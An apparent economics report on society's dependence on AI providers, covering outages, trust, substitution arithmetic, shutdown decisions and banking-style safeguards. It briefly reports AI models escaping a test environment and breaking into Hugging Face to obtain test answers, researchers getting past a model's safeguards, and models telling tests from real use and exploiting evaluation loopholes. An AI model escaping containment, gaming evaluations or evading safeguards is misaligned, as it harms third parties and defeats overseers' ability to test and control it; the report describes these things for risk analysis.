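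By contrast, Cecchetti and colleagues cite 2024 work by Klingbeil and others in which people relied too much on advice they knew came from AI. They followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and was against their own interests.

Both findings fit the pattern that Cecchetti and colleagues draw from research on trust. People are at first more sceptical of algorithms than of other people. Once they trust an algorithm, they check it less than they would check a person, but they also lose that trust faster and forgive less when they learn of its errors. Whether people keep their trust may depend on whether they can see the errors. A wrong forecast becomes obvious when the true figure arrives, but a language model writes its mistakes in the same fluent, confident prose as its correct answers. If so, users' trust can keep growing while a failure goes unnoticed, until a public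 announcement shows everyone the errors at once.

Today's users may not react like the people in the 2015 experiments. Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly has seen it make mistakes, so news of another one is less of a shock. Most people can also edit what a language model gives them, and Dietvorst's participants tolerated errors when they could adjust the forecasts. Finally, people in the experiments could switch freely to another forecaster, while a firm that drops its AI system has to find someone else to do the work.

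Customers may be less forgiving than the firms that use AI. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan on decisions about workers. Participants said beforehand that they would prefer an algorithm to decide, but they were more dissatisfied with decisions they found unfair when an algorithm had made them than when a person had. A company might therefore have to withdraw an AI system that its managers still considered reliable, because its customers wouldn't accept the system's mistakes.

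Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. An earlier survey by the same group, which Cecchetti and colleagues use, covered 17 of these countries. By 2025, trust in those countries had fallen and use had risen.

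The share of EU companies outside finance that reported using AI also rose from 8% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that trust and use can diverge because people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. These motives remain after a newspaper reports a failure, so a fall in trust alone is a poor predictor of whether users will leave all at once.

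### Did customers leave after bad news?

Events since 2025 provide rough evidence on this question. Danielsson describes one of the most alarming, a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Two of the models found a previously unknown software flaw, broke out of their closed environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test answers. Danielsson calls it the first known case of AI carrying out a real attack without a person directing it.

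ChatGPT's outage on 3 September drew many times more complaints than Claude's, which rules out a collapse in the number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI could still have lost some business customers, who rarely complain on public websites.

Anthropic's silent failures in 2025 are a better test of the argument about errors, because they affected answers customers had paid for. The company published its explanation that September. A few months later, Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, still ranked it first for business spending on language models. The ranking can't show how much more Anthropic would have earned without the failures, but a run would have been hard to miss.

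These cases also fit the theory's condition for a run. The attack on Hugging Face gave little evidence about whether ChatGPT's answers were right, so most customers had no new reason to check their work. Anthropic had fixed its faults by the time it explained them. Customers who stayed weren't harmed by others leaving in either case. The theory would predict few departures here, and it doesn't rule out a run among investors who had borrowed to buy the same assets. Measuring smaller effects would require a provider to publish how many customers it lost in the weeks after a disclosure and in an ordinary month.

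### When a government withdraws the model

Users can also lose access to a model at the same time without losing confidence in it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department and calls it unprecedented.

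The order covered only foreigners, but everyone lost access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could do them too.

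The shutdown lasted almost three weeks. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the restrictions, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to the public. No outage in the previous sections lasted nearly as long, apart from the repairs after the CrowdStrike crash.

Most users could cope fairly easily with the loss of Fable 5 because the government's order left them a substitute. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have rebuilt their work around it, and users could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Losing a model that had been in use for a year would have been much harder. A support desk would have had to rewrite its instructions, repeat its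 checks and find out which kinds of cases the replacement got wrong, without notice.

Some of the usual protections against outages would not have helped. Fable 5 also became unavailable through the cloud companies that resell Claude, so a contract with one of them was no fallback. A second AI provider offered less protection than it seemed to, because the same government could restrict both. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A firm running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected.

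Cecchetti and colleagues had warned that a court ruling, for example on the use of copyrighted training data, could make a provider's system unusable, and that this could strain the whole financial system if there were only a few alternatives. They didn't mention export controls, which in this case took effect much faster than a court ruling would. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so customers had no chance to prepare or judge how long the shutdown would last.

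Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A software team that had tested its work on Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July, including the cases that now went to Opus 4.8.

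## How large could the damage be, and could it be catastrophic?

Losing Fable 5 for almost three weeks did little damage because few firms depended on it. To estimate the cost of a wider loss of AI, economists can start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation, when an industry becomes less productive, the percentage fall in GDP equals the industry's sales as a share of GDP times the percentage fall in its productivity. If oil sales equal 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less productive, GDP falls by about 0.02%.

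No other fact about oil affects this estimate, including who buys it and what they make with it. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that this result depends on perfect competition. In a competitive market every buyer values one more barrel at its price, so the price already measures what the economy loses when it has one barrel fewer.

### Large shocks to things that are hard to replace

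The price measures only the value of the last barrel, but a country that loses nine barrels in ten also loses barrels its users would have paid far more to keep. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to large shocks like this. They point out that Walmart and the American electricity industry have similar sales, so by Hulten's theorem the same size of shock to either should reduce output by the same amount. Yet most people would expect losing most of the electricity supply to be much worse than losing most Walmart stores.

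The difference comes from how easily people can switch to something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Buyers switch readily when σ is above 1 and need both inputs when it is below 1. At zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, like a car and its wheels.

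Suppose an economy spends 5% of its budget on AI and 95% on everything else. The supply of AI then falls to a fraction x of its usual level, while everything else stays the same. If normal output is 1, output becomes

output = [0.95 + 0.05 × x^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

or x^0.05 when σ is exactly 1. The table shows how much output the economy loses.

| Fall in the supply of AI | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | In between (σ = 1) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
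|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 31% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 21% | 83% |

Multiplying AI's 5% share of spending by a 90% fall in its supply gives a loss of 4.5%, which is right only if other inputs are perfect substitutes for AI. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, AI's share stays at 5% as supply falls, and the losses compound to about 11%. If σ is 0.5, users bid up the price of the remaining AI so much that its share rises from 5% to 34%, and each further cut causes a larger loss than the last. For a 20% fall in supply, the elasticity makes little difference to the loss.

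Oil behaved like a hard-to-replace input in the 1970s. Baqaee reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for this change almost triples the estimated cost of the decade's oil shocks.

Many inputs seem hard to replace. Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, estimated the elasticity of substitution for 174 American industries and found an average of 0.49, with 86% of industries below 1. The individual estimates are noisy, since about 14% are zero or negative, and negative values make no sense for firms that minimise costs. The estimates also cover ordinary inputs, and AI may be easier or harder to replace. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025), which simulates the failure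 of individual firms, uses an elasticity of 0.5 in its main case. It finds that the economy can replace most firms but cannot replace a few critical ones.

Moving workers can reduce the damage. If the 90% fall happens because the people who make the input have become much less productive, and others can freely join them, Baqaee and Farhi's formula gives a loss of 19% at σ = 0.5 instead of 31%. For AI, the equivalent is having people who are able to take over the work and available when the failure happens.

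### What happened when Germany lost its gas

The best recent test of this arithmetic involved natural gas. Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia in 2021, and after the invasion of Ukraine its economists argued about what a sudden cut-off would do. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, look back on that argument, in which they had taken part. If nothing could replace gas, a 20% cut in its supply would reduce production by 20%. With an elasticity of just 0.05, the loss would be only 2.7%. (These figures imply that gas made up about 1% of costs.)

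Their group forecast that a cut-off would cost 1 to 3% of GDP in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the cost at 6 to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy.

Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. Germans used about 20% less gas over the following winter, and GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole hardly suffered, partly because firms could import what their usual suppliers no longer made. These figures understate the harm to workers, because real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950.

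Moll and colleagues were defending their own forecast, but the much larger losses that others predicted clearly didn't happen. Germany's experience is evidence against the idea that losing a widely shared input must bring down everyone who depends on it. It is less reassuring about a near-total loss of AI, because Germany lost only a fifth of its gas. With the same elasticity and 1% share, a 90% fall in supply would cut output by about 87%. Germany also had months to fill its storage tanks, and it could buy the same gas from other countries. Few users can stockpile AI's answers, and a rival provider's model won't behave exactly the same way.

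### How the reliance ratio and time change the loss

When a firm loses its AI completely, its reliance ratio, R, determines how much of the work it can save. It can redo a fraction 1/R of the failed work, so x in the formula is 1/R. With a 5% weight and an elasticity of 0.5, output becomes

output = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × R)

If every firm had a ratio of 2, losing all AI would cut output by about 5%. At a ratio of 5 the loss would be 17%, at 10 it would be 31%, and at 19, the support desk's ratio, it would be 47%. The last figures are only illustrations, because nobody has tested whether elasticities stay the same in such extreme shortages and the formula assumes no work can wait.

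Much work can wait for a day, so a short outage costs less than the formula implies. After a week or two, deadlines pass and customers leave, while firms may not yet have hired replacements or adapted to another provider. Over several months they can do both, and the elasticity rises. The daily cost of a long outage would therefore probably rise at first and then fall, so outages of a few weeks could cost the most per day. The cloud outages in the earlier sections were mostly too short to test this.

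### How much does the economy depend on AI now?

National statistics don't yet classify AI as an industry. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, write that little is known about AI production or its effect on the economy. PIIE (2026), a paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimates that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. At that share, a 90% fall in AI input would reduce output by about 1% if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is 2, and by about 7% if it is 0.5.

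But sales may be a poor measure of dependence. Hulten's theorem assumes perfect competition, while AI has few large providers. A falling price can also hide growing dependence. In the example where AI starts at 5% of spending, if σ is 0.5 and the supply of AI grows tenfold, its share drops to about 0.5%. Multiplying that share by a 90% fall in supply would suggest a loss of less than 0.5%. The formula gives 4.5%, because the fall would return supply to its original level and erase everything the economy had gained from the extra AI.

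Surveys of working time avoid this problem. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that American workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, and that it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Without it, output might fall by about 2% if workers could go back to their old methods, or by about 6% if they could do nothing in the hours when they normally use AI. The US economy produces roughly 120 billion dollars per working day, so a day without any generative AI would cost about 3 to 8 billion dollars, not counting any work made up later.

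These figures are based on workers' own estimates, and they leave out systems like the support desk's, which answer customers without an employee. But they suggest that most people could still manage without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

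Forecasts of AI's future economic importance vary widely. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes a calculation, based on Hulten's theorem, that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. If that were right, going back to working without AI would lower productivity only slightly even in the 2030s, as long as people could still do the work. But the calculation is deliberately conservative, and the time savings workers already report suggest that its estimate is too low.

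### Why people might not switch off an unsafe system

So far, the damage has come from people losing access to AI they wanted to keep using. The argument that the damage could be much worse is about AI that people should stop using but can't easily give up.

Suppose the same AI system sets drug doses in hospitals, approves payments for banks, balances the grid for power companies and tracks incoming missiles for armed forces. Researchers then find signs that attackers can control the system, or that it is working against its users. Switching it off would remove the danger, but would also delay treatment, freeze payments, risk blackouts and weaken the country's defences. These harms could worsen one another, since hospitals need electricity and power companies need to pay their suppliers.

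Switching the system off would cause a certain loss, S, while leaving it on would do harm H with probability p. It makes sense for a government in this position to switch it off once p × H reaches S. If H is 1,000 and S is 10, the government should act once it thinks there is a 1% chance that the fears are right. If S is 100, the threshold is 10%, and if S is 500, it is 50%. If new evidence doubled the estimated probability each month, starting from 1%, a government facing a loss of 10 would act at once, one facing a loss of 100 would wait more than three months, and one facing a loss of 500 would wait more than five.

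Officials who wait have a good reason, because switching off too early would do real harm. They face a bad choice because earlier decisions made S so large. Waiting also gives the danger time to grow, and S grows too if other organisations adopt the system in the meantime. In defence, a country that switches off its military AI alone may be weaker than a rival that keeps using a similar system, so each might wait for the other.

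The government may also not discover that a model has a dangerous ability until many organisations depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Governments do hesitate in this way, as Germany did over Russian gas. Moll and colleagues report that the German government feared an economic catastrophe and kept buying the gas, and that many people thought it had softened its support for Ukraine partly to avoid a cut-off. Russia cut off the gas anyway. Moll and colleagues calculate that even if the flow had stopped in March 2022, German storage would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the next winter, so Germany's leaders probably overestimated how much the country depended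 on the gas. People who run an AI system could make the same mistake, especially if they have never tried to work without it.

### Gradual loss of control

In a version of the argument without a sudden discovery, people hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind, in which ordinary people have some power today because economies, states and cultures depend on their labour, thinking and consent. If AI can supply these instead, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose much of their force.

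This would affect the decision to switch off an unsafe system in a way the formula leaves out. The people it harms would have less power to make anyone act, while the organisations that profit from it would keep theirs. This could happen even if no individual transfer of authority looked dangerous.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break this route into three steps. AI systems take over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and then people lose any realistic way to regain it. Only the last step makes the loss permanent, and each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't prove the later steps, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

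### Can fallbacks keep withdrawal possible?

The main reply to these arguments is that people can still make choices that affect S. If a hospital's staff practise every month setting doses without AI, the hospital can switch the system off for a day with little harm. If S is 10 instead of 500, officials can switch the system off on weak evidence and turn it back on if the evidence proves wrong.

*The AI Resilience Gap* proposes a way to find out where this is possible. A firm first lists every AI component that its important services rely on, including those inside products it has bought, and then asks what would happen without each one. A component is "degradable" if the service could continue through a manual process or simple fixed rules without causing more disruption than the firm has decided it can tolerate. It is "irreducible" if no such alternative exists. The irreducible components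 matter most for switching off unsafe systems, and a firm can't prepare for their loss until it knows about them. The paper warns that these lists are often incomplete.

Governments also have options other than leaving a system on or removing it all at once. They could stop it from acting on its own but still let staff read its advice, or remove it from the power grid first and from office work later. An older model may also serve as a temporary replacement, as one did for users of Fable 5, unless it has the same flaw.

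The reply is strongest now, because most organisations worked without these systems a few years ago and still employ people who remember how. It gets weaker if those people leave or lose their skills and firms redesign their work around AI. Keeping a fallback also costs money every year, while much of the benefit goes to others. A bank that can safely switch off its AI helps protect its customers' other banks and its government's freedom to act, but it can't charge them for that. Firms will therefore probably keep fewer fallbacks than society needs unless someone requires or pays for them.

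This disagreement is mostly about whether organisations will maintain their fallbacks, which researchers could measure. A regulator could ask hospitals to run a ward without AI for one day each year and record what went wrong. Worsening results would support the pessimists.

### How likely are the bad cases?

No one seems to have published odds for an outage lasting a whole day, a hidden flaw that takes months to find, or a dangerous model that everyone has to stop using. The closest evidence is a survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 how likely 24 types of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The experts answered three times and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

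Past outages are a better guide than expert opinion to the chance of a day-long outage. Between July 2024 and November 2026, the CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft outages each disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in any given year is about 70%. But all three started at cloud and software companies, and most of the AI providers' outages lasted only a few hours. A day without any of the big AI providers is much less likely, since the longest overlap among three of them on 3 September 2026 was 93 minutes.

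Even that unlikely day would fall far short of a catastrophe by the survey's definition. At 3 to 8 billion dollars a day, losing all generative AI would take about 13 to 37 working days to cost the United States 100 billion dollars, assuming nobody caught up on the work. Individual users could still suffer serious harm on the first day if, for example, an emergency service had no other way to handle calls.

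Anthropic has already had failures that went unnoticed for weeks, and one of the failures Wu recorded in a single assistant lasted 60 days. A similar flaw is therefore close to certain to occur somewhere in the next few years. It is harder to estimate how many important decisions it would affect before anyone noticed.

Repairing the damage could take much longer than causing it. Suppose a flaw makes the support desk's AI system get one extra case in a hundred wrong for 100 working days. That adds 950 wrong answers, the same as the number of cases the system handles in a day. The desk would have to search 95,000 answers to find them, whereas after an outage it would know which cases it had missed. If reading an answer takes a tenth of the time needed to redo it, the search alone would take the checking staff 190 working days. A bank that had approved loans with the same flaw would also have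 to deal with borrowers who had already spent the money.

Experts didn't rate this risk separately. Under a business-as-usual scenario, they gave false or misleading information from AI a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but that category covers all false information that AI spreads unintentionally, including errors that people notice at once. They ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th of the 24 risks for severity, though it came eighth when they named their top concerns. They still gave overreliance and unsafe use more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. These odds seem high for a hidden flaw alone, because it would need to affect a great many similar decisions to cause a catastrophe.

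The hardest case would be a dangerous model that everyone must stop using, because governments would have to agree and might fail to. They also couldn't recall an open-weight model, since anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep running it. Such copies protect firms from an outage or an American export order, but they would also keep a dangerous model in use.

The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyber attacks, would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% with sensible precautions. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the figures were about 17% and 9%. These estimates cover harm by any route, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from people finding a danger but being unwilling to switch the system off.

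The experts' odds may well be too high. Specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than most. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, since its $100 billion threshold is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. In forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, the odds were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. In one tournament, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction this century was about 3%.

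The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the odds this way because the risks probably overlap. For example, a stolen model that helps someone attack a power grid could count under several headings.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the permanent loss of human control. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an outage from past outages, but nobody has a record of societies that tried to withdraw an AI system and failed.

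## Which safeguards from banking would work for AI?

A firm that keeps a fallback for its AI provider pays the full cost while others share the benefit, and banks face a similar temptation to skimp on safety. Bank owners earn more by borrowing more, but depositors, other banks and taxpayers share the losses if a bank fails. Governments therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, test how they would cope in a crisis, limit how much they can lend to one borrower, and lend to them in emergencies. Regulators could copy some of these tools for AI almost directly, but others depend on features of money that staff and computers lack.

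### Required spare capacity

International rules require a bank to have own funds worth at least 3% of its assets and other exposures, which caps its leverage at about 33 to 1. Banks with riskier assets need more of their own funds.

The closest AI equivalent would be a cap on the reliance ratio. If a regulator capped it at 10, the support desk would have to be able to catch and redo 95 of its 950 daily cases instead of 50. At ten cases a day for each employee, it would need nine or ten employees instead of five. It could then handle an error rate of 10%, up from 5.3%. An outage would still leave 855 cases undone, so the cap would help much more with bad answers than with outages.

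The main objection is the cost of employing people who have little to do on most days. For the desk, the cap would use up only about 5% of the saving from having AI do the work of 90 employees. But a firm that paid this cost voluntarily could lose business to rivals that didn't, so the cap would have to apply to every firm.

British financial regulators already require something looser. A firm must list its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it can stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions. These rules cover AI like any other technology, but they let the firm decide how much spare capacity it needs. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a fallback is "fictional" unless the firm has enough staff to run it, and those staff still know the work and practise it. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers'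 first questions, with a staffed call centre as the fallback. Managers may gradually shrink the call centre until it can no longer take over.

Some fallbacks need few extra staff. For example, a firm might replace its fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model. If it keeps the old rules up to date, it can return to them when the model fails, though they may work less well.

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could also require a bank that uses or oversees AI carelessly to hold more capital. That capital could pay compensation after a failure, but it couldn't do the AI's work. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, go further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that there is no equivalent of capital for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. Capital can absorb a financial loss from any cause, whereas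 staff who can rewrite an agent's bad letter can't recover a payment it has sent to a thief. Nagaraj and Lee calculate which combinations of safeguards would be acceptable, rather than a single required amount.

The timing of a requirement matters as well as its size. Some countries raise banks' capital requirements in booms and lower them in slumps, so that banks can use the buffer when they need it. Meng's proposed tax on handing work to AI would likewise rise during long calm periods. A cap on the reliance ratio would also need to loosen during an outage, because if the desk had to keep its checkers free, it couldn't use them to clear the queue.

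### Switching the AI off on purpose

In a stress test, bank regulators describe a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end of it. A firm can test its dependence on AI more directly by turning the AI off and watching what happens.

The test needn't harm many customers. The desk could withhold AI from a tenth of its cases for a day, leaving its five employees 95 cases to handle by hand. If they finished only 30, managers would know that the desk's real buffer was smaller than 50 and its reliance ratio was above 19. They would learn more if they didn't announce the date, since staff could otherwise prepare.

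Testing firms one at a time can't show whether a second provider could cope if they all switched to it at once. A regulator could find a capacity shortage by collecting the firms' plans and adding up the capacity they assume, without switching anything off. *The AI Resilience Gap* similarly argues that individual firms can't see how far their dependencies overlap, while authorities with a view of the whole sector can.

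Outage tests and rules that measure only hours of lost service miss silent failures. *The AI Resilience Gap* therefore proposes that firms also set a limit on wrong answers and check the AI with test questions whose answers they already know.

The desk could send its AI system 100 such questions a day. If the system normally gets 1% of answers wrong, and four or more errors trigger an alarm, the desk will have a false alarm about one day in 54. If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm has a 74% chance of going off on the first day. Smaller faults are much harder to catch. Anthropic's routing error of 2025 affected about 0.8% of requests at first. Even if every one of those requests had produced a wrong answer, the alarm would have gone off on only about one day in nine. With 1,000 questions a day and an alarm at 18 errors, the alarm would have gone off about every other day, and false alarms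 would have been about as rare as before.

Test questions measure the AI, but the buffer also depends on how well staff notice its mistakes. A manager could measure this by adding known errors to the answers that staff review.

### Limits on relying on one provider

International rules generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to a quarter of its core capital, so that a single default can't ruin it. Applying this limit literally to AI would be unworkable. The desk could send each provider no more than a quarter of the work the firm can redo, so it would have to split its 950 cases among 76 providers. Even if it could send each provider as much as the firm can redo, it would need 19.

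A sensible limit would also account for how quickly another provider can take over. The desk gets about two cases a minute over an eight-hour day, so if it can switch providers within 25 minutes, only about 50 cases fail, and its staff can redo them. A regulator could therefore set a maximum switching time instead of a maximum share.

The second provider must also have room for the extra work and a model good enough to do it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) gives banks a way to make a first comparison. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, matched 452 public tests to 41 kinds of work, such as processing information, and grouped these into 38 areas of banking. The method compares 288 models in pairs on each test and gives more weight to tests that still separate the best models. A bank can then see whether a possible substitute is weaker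 at the work it would take over, which an overall ranking may hide.

These scores rank models, but a bank can't use them to work out how many extra mistakes a substitute would make. To find out, it has to run both models on the same past cases. Suppose the desk finds that its usual model gets 1% wrong and the substitute 3%. If it always sent a third of its cases to the substitute, it would have about six more errors a day, which its staff could easily fix. In return, it would know that the substitute works, and an outage at the main provider would stop only two-thirds of its cases until it moved them to the substitute.

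Each extra provider also brings fixed costs. According to Hudson, a bank must complete security and supplier checks, sign data-handling agreements, and set up access controls before it can try a model on its own data. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends software that lets a firm change providers without rebuilding its applications, though many firms can come to depend on the same software.

The strongest argument for using several providers is that one large failure harms the economy more than two failures half its size. In the earlier calculation, with AI at 5% of spending and hard to replace, losing 90% of the supply cuts output by 31% for as long as the loss lasts. If two separate failures of the same length each remove 45%, each cuts output by only about 4%. Splitting work among providers may not reduce the number of failures, but it makes the worst ones much less likely as long as the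 providers fail at different times.

Concentration also has the benefit that one repair can reach everyone, as Google's did in June 2025. If a thousand firms ran their own copies of an open-weight model, each would have to install the repair itself, and some would be slow. A central provider can also send a fault to everyone, as CrowdStrike did, but it can limit that danger by releasing changes gradually and still repair faults quickly.

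Nagaraj and Lee side with those who want less concentration, and recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before a failure occurs. In their model, many agents run on the same foundation model, and adding more agents doesn't dilute the worst losses because a fault in the foundation model affects them all. Dividing the agents into separate groups limits how far a fault can spread from one agent to another, but doesn't remove the fault they share. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to decide how strict a limit should be.

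Such limits would help less against errors that rival models share or orders from the American government. To protect itself from those, a firm needs staff, fixed rules or a model it can run itself.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit, which gives investors time to think and buyers time to enter the market. Software circuit breakers stop sending requests to a failing service and try again after a pause, which prevents the kind of retry storm that Pandey and Singh saw among their 100 agents.

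Wrong answers could also trigger a circuit breaker. Suppose the desk pauses its AI system, so that staff handle 50 cases and 900 wait until the next day. If a wrong answer does 30 times as much harm as a day's delay, and nobody would have caught the errors, a pause is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 3.2%. A hospital that couldn't safely delay its work would set a much higher error limit, unless it had a fallback.

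Cecchetti and colleagues expect financial markets to need broader and more frequent halts as AI speeds up trading. They warn that prices can become much more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, and that trading may move to countries with looser rules. Customers of an AI service have less reason to rush to use it before a pause, but they may well move to a provider that pauses less often.

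According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also promised in November to provide ways to shut down their own models, but the French group CeSIA objected that the agreement lacks teeth. Even a company that keeps this promise may hesitate to shut down a model if hospitals depend on it and have no other way to work.

A pause can't undo harm that has already happened. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model, monitoring and intervening while agents are running can't change the chance of an irreversible disaster. This follows largely from their assumption that such controls can't catch the irreversible action in time. In practice, a bank can delay large payments for an hour so that a person can review them and cancel some that would otherwise be irreversible. But the result supports not giving an agent the power to send money if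 it never needs to.

### Emergency capacity

When a sound bank runs short of cash, a central bank can lend it money, usually against collateral. This works partly because a central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs. No government can create computer chips on demand, so an emergency reserve for AI would have to be built in advance.

A public reserve would also have to be large. If Anthropic handles 40% of businesses' work with language models, in line with Menlo Ventures' estimate of its share of spending, the other providers would have to handle 67% more work than usual to replace it. A reserve equal to 10% of all normal use would cover only a quarter of Anthropic's share. Officials would need to decide who gets access first, with hospitals and emergency services presumably near the top of the list.

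A reserve of computing power wouldn't have to stand idle. Some factories pay less for electricity because they accept that the supplier may cut them off in a shortage. A government could make similar contracts with owners of data centres, who would use the computers for research or training new models until an emergency. The government would still need a model to run on those computers, and a failed provider might be unable or unwilling to supply its own. An open-weight or publicly owned model would avoid this problem, as long as it didn't share the flaw that caused the emergency.

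Firms might respond to the reserve by cutting their own fallbacks, just as banks may take more risks if they expect a rescue. Central banks limit this risk-taking by lending against good collateral, which many banks deposit in advance. The AI equivalent would be to admit only firms that had tested their work on the reserve model within the past year. This requirement would also make the reserve more useful, since a firm that had never tried the model would lose hours adapting to it.

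Cecchetti and colleagues want central banks to consider whether their existing lending can reach enough kinds of institution quickly enough once AI speeds up markets. Faster, broader lending would help a fund that suddenly needed cash because of an AI error, but not a firm whose AI had stopped working.

### Why insurers avoid the biggest failures

Governments insure bank deposits partly so that customers have no reason to join a run. AI users seldom gain by leaving a provider before others do, so insurance would mainly compensate them for damage. This insurance becomes much more expensive if one provider's failure brings claims from many clients at once.

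Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Losses average $10 million a year whether they are separate or all come from one shared failure. The insurer must also keep enough money available to pay in a very bad year. Suppose this costs 8% a year.

| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims in a year | $10 million | $10 million |
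| Claims in a very bad year | $21 million | $1,000 million |
| Premium needed per client | About $11,000 | About $89,000 |

Claims exceed $21 million in less than one year in a thousand if failures are separate. But a shared failure makes every client claim in the same year, and each would have to pay about nine times its average loss for cover, so few would buy it. The insurer also has to guess the 1% figure, because there have been too few large failures to measure it.

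*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers' public statements suggest that some will cover declining model performance or an AI system that makes things up. Munich Re has sold cover against declining performance since 2018. Leung and colleagues identify dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one client but couldn't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many clients.

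Insurers may already be exposed to such a mistake. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so an insurer could owe money for a failure it never charged for. Trout and colleagues think most insured AI risk is hidden in this way. Insurers can remove it by adding exclusions, but then their clients bear the losses themselves.

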